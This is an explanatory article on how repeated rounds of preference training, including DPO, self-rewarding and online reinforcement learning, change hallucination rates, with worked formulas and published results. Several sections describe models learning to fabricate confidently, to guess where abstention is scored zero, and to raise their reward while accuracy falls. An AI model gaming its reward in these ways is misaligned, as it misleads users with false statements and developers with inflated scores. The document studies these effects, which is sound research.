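# Factual accuracy and hallucination under repeated rounds of preference training

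## How repeated preference training works and how factual errors are counted

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By this point the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and usually also to imitate sample answers to instructions. Developers have the model write several answers to one prompt, have a judge score or rank them, and adjust the model so that answers like the highest-rated one become more probable. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so it is usually another model, or sometimes the model being trained. Developers often repeat the cycle, each time with new answers from the latest version of the model.

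The training cycle is meant to make answers more liked, which does not necessarily make them more true. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may write a confident sentence about Sydney, or it may write "Canberra" and stop. Annotators may well prefer the sentence about Sydney. A model that learns from their choice will produce more hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported factual statements presented as true. If the judge knew the capital, the same cycle would make hallucinations less common. Whether errors become rarer or more common over repeated cycles is therefore an open question. The answer should depend a good deal on what the judge rewards, and it also depends on how errors are counted.

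### One round, and the next

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe the cycle in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate human-written answers. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers, with some randomness so that they differed. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, with the best marked as preferred and the worst as rejected. If their scores tied, the pair was discarded. Training on the resulting 3,964 pairs produced the next model.

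One round consists of sampling answers from the current model, having them judged, and training on the result. The second round repeats this with the newly trained model, and here it yielded 6,942 pairs. Fresh sampling matters because the new model writes different answers. Mistakes that lowered an answer's score in the first round should appear less often among the second round's candidates, while mistakes that raised it should appear more often. A mistake may even appear in all four candidates, and then no pair can train the model to avoid it.

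Yuan and colleagues count the imitation stage as their first iteration, so their third model has gone through only two rounds of preference training.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), adding a second round of training improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems more than doubling the number of preference pairs in a single round. Two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% for the larger single round. A third round reached 81.1% and a fourth 81.6%, so the gains had nearly stopped by then. Responses were judged against known correct answers, and the advantage of repeated rounds may not hold when the judge makes mistakes.

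### What the training step does

Most of the studies on repeated training use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, which is normally a copy of the language model from before this stage.

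DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues assume, following the standard Bradley-Terry model of choice, that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They then show that under the best solution to the penalised problem, an answer's reward can be read off from the language model itself. It equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become relative to the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. In a comparison of two answers the common term cancels, which leaves this loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

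$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one ("loser"). The loss is averaged over the $|\mathcal{D}|$ preference pairs in the set $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The shift $d(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the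 reference.

Suppose the pair is the Australian one, with Sydney preferred. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the Sydney answer ten times as probable as it was and the Canberra answer a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. This counts as an improvement because the formula has no term for whether an answer is correct.

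Two features of the loss matter for factual accuracy. First, it applies to whole answers, so if a preferred biography contains fourteen true statements and six false ones, training favours all twenty. Second, it rewards only the gap between the two answers. Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO the preferred solutions became less probable as training went on, while the rejected ones fell faster. They added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it.

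### From one-off DPO to online reinforcement learning

In the original form of DPO, developers sample answers, collect preferences and train the model only once, so the judge never evaluates the trained model's answers. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended this to iterative DPO, in which each round draws new pairs from the latest model but uses the same external judge. Self-rewarding training (Yuan and colleagues) is iterative DPO in which the model being trained is also the judge, so both the judge and the answers change each round.

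Online reinforcement learning is the extreme case of repeated training. The model writes answers, receives scores and is updated slightly, and the updated model writes the next answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

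Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare these regimes by $s$, the number of training updates between one sampling of answers and the next. One-off DPO has $s = \infty$ and fully online training has $s = 1$. Iterative DPO lies between, usually with a large $s$; Pang and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 5,000 steps per round. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, one-off DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 47.4% to 53.7%. Sampling again every 100 steps gave 58.9%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. On AlpacaEval, where a stronger model judges general helpfulness, one-off DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, DPO with $s = 10$ won 81.6% and online DPO 83.1%. In both tests, most of the gain over one-off DPO came from sampling again at all, not from doing so at every update. These scores measure mathematics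 and helpfulness, so the same may not hold for factual errors, but they give some reason to think that evidence from online training bears on training in rounds.

Studies also differ in whether they update the reference model between rounds. Pang and colleagues replaced it each round with the previous round's model. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and updated it in others. With a fixed reference, the penalty restrains the model's total change from its starting point. If the reference is updated each round, the penalty restrains only the change within that round, and small changes can add up.

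### Three kinds of judge

Any information about facts has to come from the judge, because neither the loss nor the value of $s$ contains any. The judges in this literature fall into three kinds.

A **general-helpfulness judge** scores overall quality, with no separate check of facts. Yuan and colleagues had their model award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these points is for accuracy, so an error lowers the score only if the judging model notices it. The instructions mention using web search, but Yuan and colleagues say in a footnote that their model could not search. Reward models trained on human preferences also belong here, because they return a single number for the whole answer. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue that one number is likely to under-represent factual accuracy, and that standard rewards tend to favour longer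 and more detailed answers.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes both of the other kinds. Both begin with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, breaking a sampled answer into short single claims. For example, one sample biography in the paper describes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951, which gives separate claims about his instrument, birthplace and birth year.

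To score a biography by **the model's own confidence**, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. They had a model, usually the base model from which training started, answer each question 20 times, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. A claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the biography's score is the average over all its claims. The method needs no encyclopedia. It relies on the finding that large models tend to be right more often when their answers are consistent, so it fails where a model is consistently wrong. The score also doesn't depend on whether the largest group agrees with the original claim, so a false birth year can score well if the model reliably gives the true one when asked directly.

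They used **an outside source** by having a smaller model check each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, and scored the biography by the share of claims that the article supported. This method can catch a confident mistake, but only where a suitable text exists and the smaller model reads it correctly. For questions with one known answer, the outside source can simply be an answer key, as it was for Pang and colleagues.

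Even when claims are checked against an outside source, developers must still decide what to reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper on online training, points out that rewarding a high share of correct claims tends to produce shorter and less detailed answers. If detail is also rewarded, a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements. Checking each claim is also slow, which is a serious problem in online training because every new answer needs a score before the next update.

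### Counting errors in short answers

The simplest tests consist of short questions, each with one right answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and these marks are used to calculate three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The abstention rate is the share of all questions that it declines to answer or says it doesn't know the answer to. Accuracy on attempted questions is the share of correct answers among the questions it tries to answer.

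Comparing how often models hallucinate requires the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, because accuracy alone can mislead. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested two leading models of that year. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, but it got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%. Claude therefore gave far fewer false answers despite its lower overall accuracy. It was also more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 44.5% against about 38% for GPT-4o.

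Wei and colleagues also combine overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions into an F-score, their harmonic mean, on which GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Claude (38.4 to 35.0). They admit that this score can reward guessing. With $c$ correct answers out of $n$ questions, of which the model attempts $a$, the F-score equals $2c/(n+a)$. One more attempt raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model at 38 gains from any guess with better than a 19% chance. As an alternative, they suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, equal to the reward for a correct answer, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude −7.2.

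These measures mean different things on different question sets. Natural Questions, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), consists of real Google search queries, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. It began as a reading test, in which a system gets the text as well as the question. To test recall, researchers give the model only the question, so it has to answer from what it has stored. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this "closed-book" use. Yuan and colleagues used Natural Questions as one of their benchmarks. By 2024, Wei and colleagues considered it too easy for the strongest models.

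Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a harder test of recall with 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and a second person had to reach the same reference answer independently. A wrong name counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it is unsure.

TruthfulQA measures resistance to popular error more than recall, although people often cite it as if it were a recall test. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to draw out common misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The typical wrong answer is one that the model has read many times, and the larger models of the time generally did worse than smaller ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans count "No comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that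 learned to decline every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. For this reason, they score informativeness separately.

### Counting errors in long answers

A biography or an explanation contains dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single mark will not do. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed breaking the answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checking each of them. They had models write biographies of 183 people and compared the claims with English Wikipedia. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the source supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

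$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

FActScore is the average precision over the prompts that the model answers. Abstentions and response length don't affect the score, so a model that writes one safe sentence about each person can score very well.

To correct for this, later work adds a measure of how much the answer contains. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer ought to include, so researchers pick a target number of supported claims, $K$, and define recall as

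$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right).$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR_K/(P+R_K)$, or zero if the source supports none of the claims. The published figure is normally the average of these scores over all answers in the test set. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets $K$ to the median number of claims per answer across all the models compared, and takes its evidence from Google Search. It counts a claim as unsupported if the search results either contradict it or fail to settle it. When people checked 320 claims, they found that the evidence contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided, so an "unsupported" claim is not always false.

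F1@K can reward guessing, which matters a great deal for repeated training. When an answer has at most $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(K+T)$, the same form as the F-score for short questions. As with that score, adding a claim raises F1@K on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Beyond $K$ supported claims, recall stays at 1 and only precision affects the score.

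### A worked example

For example, a model might answer a prompt with 20 claims before training, 14 of them supported. After several rounds of training with a judge that scores detailed answers higher, it might answer the same prompt with 40 claims, 26 of them supported. For simplicity, this example counts every unsupported claim as false.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 14 | 26 |
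| False claims | 6 | 14 |
| Precision | 70% | 65% |
| F1@15 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| F1@20 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| F1@100 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The numbers in the example are invented, but their sizes are plausible. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained an average of 27.6 claims, 12.0 of them supported, and that its answers to more general factual requests contained 29.4, with 19.9 supported. The lower accuracy of the added material is also realistic. In the example, 12 of the 20 new claims (60%) are supported, and Min and colleagues found that precision declines towards the end of an answer in every model they studied.

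Precision has fallen by five points and the number of false claims has more than doubled, but F1@20 has risen from 0.70 to 0.79 because the first answer fell short of the target of 20 supported claims and the second exceeds it. Which answer scores higher depends on the target, $K$. The shorter answer scores slightly higher at $K = 15$, and the longer one scores higher from $K = 16$ upwards. The values of $K$ used in practice vary widely. Amatya and colleagues set it at 20 for biographies, and one of the training methods they examined uses 100.

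Whether the model has become "more factual" depends on the measure. A reader who wants as much correct information as possible and is prepared to check it may reasonably prefer the second answer. But a reader who believes everything the model writes would pick up 14 false beliefs from the second answer, compared with 6 from the first. If a study reported only F1@20, this change would appear as an improvement.

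## What theory predicts when the same judge is applied again and again

DPO and the older reinforcement-learning method share an objective that has an exact solution. Applying that solution repeatedly gives a prediction for repeated rounds in an ideal case, where the model can represent any probability distribution and every round of training reaches its optimum.

### The idealised update

For a prompt $x$, training looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximise

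$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$. The first sum is the average score. The second is zero when the model matches its reference and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so $r(x,y) - \beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

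$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels in the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

A correct answer therefore gains on a false one only if the judge scores it higher.

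If developers replace the reference model each round, every round multiplies the odds from the previous round by the same factor. Suppose a model answers a question with a fabrication 20% of the time and correctly 80% of the time, and the judge scores the fabrication $0.5\beta$ higher than the correct answer. The factor is then $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and the odds of a fabrication rise from 0.25 to 0.41, 0.68 and 1.12 over three rounds.

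| Share of fabrications | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge favours the fabrication, reference replaced | 20% | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| Judge favours the fabrication, reference fixed | 20% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Judge favours the correct answer, reference replaced | 20% | 13% | 8% | 5% |

With the reference fixed at the original model, the optimum stays at 29% however many rounds developers run, because the formula contains only the original probabilities and the scores. If the first round stops short of the optimum, later rounds can raise the share towards 29%, but no further. If developers instead replace the reference after each round, three rounds have the same effect as one round against the original reference with a third of the penalty.

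When the reference is replaced each round, the size of the margin affects only how fast a fabrication spreads. Even a slight advantage, if it lasts, eventually takes the fabrication to 100%. A rare fabrication takes longer, and one that starts at 1% passes 50% in the tenth round.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, a margin of $0.5\beta$ is a score difference of only 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with that margin picks the fabrication in about 51 of 100 comparisons. If it picked the fabrication in 60 of 100, the optimum after a single round would already be 94% fabrications. Real rounds usually move a model only part of the way to the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed. If the judge picked the fabrication every time, DPO would have no finite optimum. Its loss would keep falling as the gap between the two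 answers widened, and only the length of training would limit the gap, so a fixed reference would protect much less than the table suggests.

Judges that only compare answers, without scoring them, lead to a similar result. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, score each answer by its probability of beating a random answer from the current model, and they replace the reference each round. With only two possible answers, the odds again change by a constant factor each round. With more answers, the judge's preferences may run in a circle, so that no single answer beats all the others. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all $T$ rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. The gap to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$,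 provided that developers take smaller steps when they plan more rounds. But the equilibrium depends on the judge's preferences, so if the judge prefers one fabrication to every other answer, the equilibrium is that fabrication.

### Errors that fall first and rise later

Real models can give many different false answers to a question, and the judge will score some higher than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for this case. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula holds for any property that an answer either has or lacks. If $p$ is the share of false answers under the reference model, one idealised round changes it by

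$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{false}} - m_{\text{true}}\big)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_{\text{false}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the model's false answers, and $m_{\text{true}}$ is the same average over the true ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the model already gives nearly all true or nearly all false answers.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. A judge that prefers true answers on average can therefore still increase the share of false ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that whether that share rises or falls can change as the pressure to score well grows. Replacing the reference each round increases that pressure.

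An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct and score 0, 18% are dull fabrications that score $-\beta$, and 2% are vivid fabrications that score $+\beta$. The average fabrication scores $0.8\beta$ below a correct answer, so the judge looks sound. Over four rounds, with the reference replaced each round, the share of fabrications goes from 20% to 13%, then 18%, 34% and 58%. The first round removes most of the dull fabrications, but in later rounds the vivid ones increase faster than the dull ones decline. A developer who measured errors only after the first round would report that they had fallen by a third.

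Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that reweighting answers is sure to raise their average quality if, on every prompt, the judge's weights correlate positively with true quality. For the trained model to improve too, it must closely reproduce the reweighted answers. The correlation is hard to achieve on factual questions, where they found almost no gain from a model's judgements of its own answers.

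### When the model is its own judge

In the simplest version of self-judging, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The update then raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1, so $\beta = 1$ squares the odds between any two answers.

Suppose a model answers one two-choice question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If developers update both the judge and the reference each round, accuracy on the first question rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds, while accuracy on the second falls to 31%, 16% and then 4%. Average accuracy stays at 50%, but the model becomes far more certain, with the average probability of its preferred answer rising from 60% to 96%.

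Fixing the reference slows this process but, at $\beta = 1$, doesn't stop it as long as the latest model remains the judge. The figure for the first question then rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over successive rounds. To hold it at 69%, developers would have to freeze the judge as well. With a stronger penalty ($\beta$ above 1), fixing the reference is enough to bring the process to a halt.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of change "sharpening". They observe that a model cannot create information by training on its own output, but may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable long answer can be intractable. Sharpening does some of that search during training, and it helps when the model's most probable answers are also its best ones.

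There is evidence that a model's more probable answers are often more accurate, at least in reasoning tasks. In one-round experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, kept the most probable and trained the model to imitate it. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by about 19% on harder mathematics problems and by 2% on grade-school ones, compared with the original model always choosing the most probable next token. But selecting the most probable answer from a larger sample sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened when the original model was poor at the task, and when the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

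Short factual answers require less search. If the right name already has the highest probability, a user can get it by always taking the model's most probable answer, so sharpening helps only users who sample answers at random. In the two-question example, the most probable answer is right on one question and wrong on the other, both before and after training.

The number of ways to word an answer also matters. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, split evenly among three wordings, and a false answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. The false wording is then the most probable single response, and the correct answer's share falls to 43%, 16% and 1% over three rounds. Grouping answers by meaning before scoring them, as Tian and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

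Sharpening does the most harm on questions that the model cannot answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the first stage of training leaves many such questions. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The differing answers are a useful sign that the model does not know the date. With enough sharpening, the model would give the same date every time, almost certainly a wrong one, and a test that looks for inconsistent answers would miss the error.

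### The 2026 guarantees for iterative self-rewarding

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give mathematical guarantees for this process over many rounds. They assume that the score is the current model's own log-probability and that the reference model is replaced every round. The theorem does not directly cover Yuan and colleagues' model, which instead wrote out a score from 0 to 5.

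The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- The type of model in use can represent the optimum that each round aims for.
- On every prompt and in every round, the most probable answer has a probability of at least $c$, which is above zero.
- That answer always leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.

With $n$ pairs per round, $T$ rounds and a suitably weak penalty, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

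$$\frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{with } u = \sqrt{1/c} \ \text{ and } \ v_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{1-T}}.$$

The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model was. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. The term $v_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues think this is why repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

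The model's confidence in its own most probable answer converges here, but neither the assumptions nor the result requires that answer to be true. The 40% question above meets the conditions on confidence and margin, because its top answer, which is wrong, has a probability of 60% and a lead of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, that grows each round. Accuracy on the question falls to 4%, and this outcome still satisfies the guarantee. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as self-correction and as a safeguard against a model amplifying its own biases. That does not follow for factual errors, and they write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

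The case for many rounds is also weaker than it first appears, because extra rounds can at most halve the total. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so $v_T$ is never larger than $u$.

The bound can also become too loose to be useful to a developer when answers are long. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs per round, and ignoring constants, the bound then exceeds 1.

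He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a related result for a judge that rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. If the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more probable, the model converges on whichever answer was most common at the start. They conclude that such training helps when the model tends to be more confident in correct answers, and amplifies errors when it does not.

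Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained a small model continuously on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On two it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and on one it turned a right answer into a wrong one. In a longer continuous run on a large set of problems, with the majority-vote reward, accuracy at first matched that of training on known answers. It later fell, while the reward kept rising.

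The idealised rule can produce such a rise and fall by itself. For example, a model might start out answering half of its questions correctly 70% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, with each round squaring the odds of a correct answer. Its average accuracy starts at 57.5%, rises to 62% and then 64%, drops to 58% and then 52%, and approaches 50%. Accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly and has little room left to improve by the third round, while accuracy on the harder ones is still falling. A study of this model that stopped after two rounds would find that training reduces errors.

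### Guess or abstain

So far, every answer in the examples has been right or wrong. If the model can also decline to answer, the outcome depends on how the judge scores an abstention. Let a correct answer earn $R$ points, a wrong one $W$ and an abstention $A$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, attempting the question earns $pR + (1-p)W$ on average. This beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{A-W}{R-W}.$$

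If errors and abstentions both score zero, the threshold is zero, so even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention could still rank below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Benchmarks are not themselves training rewards, so the argument depends on developers tuning their models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, which is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

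Some training methods build a threshold into the reward. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method whose correctness score is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. As Amatya and colleagues work out, an attempt then earns $3p - 1$ on average, so answering pays only above two-thirds confidence. (The full reward has other terms, one of which gives wrong answers some credit for accurate reasoning and so lowers the threshold a little.)

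Under the idealised update, the two scoring rules diverge over several rounds. In this example, a model's attempts at a set of questions are right 30% of the time, and it starts by declining half of the questions. Training strengthens or weakens a single tendency to attempt rather than decline, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference replaced each round.

| Per 100 questions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
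|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and abstentions score 0, right answers +1: wrong answers | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Same rule: right answers | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Right +2, wrong −1, abstain +1: wrong answers | 35 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Same rule: right answers | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Neither rule changes the model's knowledge. The first raises its measured accuracy but also leads it to produce more false statements. The second eliminates nearly all false statements but also most of the correct ones, because the model's confidence is well below two-thirds on all these questions.

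*KnowRL* tests what happens when refusals lose their reward. In a continuous run on a 7-billion-parameter model, a refusal scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold to zero. Refusals first became more common, then dropped sharply as wrong answers surged. The formula predicts the end result but not the early rise in refusals, which *KnowRL* attributes to the penalty for wrong answers making the model cautious at first.

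### What the idealisation leaves out

**Finite samples.** The formula adjusts the probability of every possible answer, but real training uses only a few. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and developers sample four answers, all four will be wrong 81% of the time, and even a perfect judge could not pick the correct one. Small samples also make majority votes unreliable. With five samples from a model that is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question, the majority is wrong in 32% of cases. DPO can also make both answers in a pair less probable, as Pang and colleagues observed, and the lost probability then goes to answers that no judge has evaluated. Wu and colleagues designed their loss partly to avoid this, by giving each answer its own target.

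**Generalisation between questions.** The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model was trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems, which it had not trained on, went from wrong to right. Training on errors therefore does not always spread them, although two mathematics problems are weak evidence about factual questions. One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so a habit such as guessing is more likely to carry over between factual questions than knowledge of the answers.

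The incentive to guess depends on this carry-over from training questions to new ones. When the model trains on a question with a reliable answer key, zero-one scoring makes the correct answer more likely relative to every other response, but it does not change the odds between a wrong answer and an abstention. The harm occurs on new questions, if the model has learned to attempt an answer but has not learned the correct one.

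If the judge changes between rounds, the margins from each round add up. A judge that favours a fabrication by $0.5\beta$ in the first round and disfavours it by the same amount in the second brings the share back to 20%. A self-rewarding model could therefore undo its early mistakes if its judgement of facts improved, or undo its early gains if that judgement deteriorated. Even a fixed judge can become less reliable over successive rounds, because it may score the new answers less accurately than the old ones.

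## Round-by-round results when the judge rewards general helpfulness

When developers use the same judge in every round, even a slight preference for or against fabrications adds up, and a judge of general helpfulness could have either preference. Two studies from 2024 reported factual benchmark scores for every round of training with such a judge. A model became worse at recalling facts in one study, while two models became better at rejecting popular misconceptions in the other.

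### Self-rewarding Llama 2 70B

Before the first round of preference training, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B both to answer prompts and to judge answers. For answering, they used 3,200 exchanges from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. For judging, they used 1,630 examples in which a short written assessment leads to a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no such assessments, so the researchers had a version of the model write them and kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings. The model therefore learned to judge roughly as those people had, and it probably also learned to overlook any factual errors they missed.

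None of the judging prompt's five points is for accuracy. The fifth comes closest because it rewards expert knowledge, but a confident fabrication can also look expert.

The starting point in the table is the model after imitation training, which the paper calls M1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
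| Natural Questions, correct | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| MMLU, correct | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Over two rounds, the win rate doubled, while the Natural Questions score fell by 3.6 points, about a tenth of its starting value.

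Yuan and colleagues don't see this as a loss of ability. They describe most of the benchmark scores as roughly similar to those of the baselines. They expected little change, or even a drop, because the training prompts resemble Open Assistant conversations and may have little to do with the skills the benchmarks test. They also point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose developers saw losses on some public benchmarks and called them an "alignment tax". The final model still scored 6.6 percentage points higher on Natural Questions than the original Llama 2's 25.30%.

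The results can also be read more pessimistically, because the original Llama 2 had no training in answering questions and is therefore a weak baseline. A model trained only on the 3,200 exchanges scored 34.35%, and after two rounds of self-rewarding the final model scored 2.5 points lower. A developer who watched only the win rate would have missed that scores fell in both rounds on seven of the nine benchmarks Yuan and colleagues ran, including ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (57.51% to 53.13%), and grade-school mathematics (60.27% to 57.70%).

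It is less clear whether the model lost knowledge. Imitation training on the 3,200 exchanges raised the score on Natural Questions by 9 points, but so few conversations can hardly have taught the model that many new answers. Most of the rise must have come from learning to answer in the form the test expects, and the later rounds may have undone some of that learning. The test counts only exact matches with a reference answer, and the model was learning to write responses more than twice as long. Accuracy on MMLU didn't change, but this doesn't rule out some loss of recall, because picking an option from a list is easier than producing a name from memory. Yuan and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. Separate counts of wrong and declined answers, or an examination of the errors, would help settle the question.

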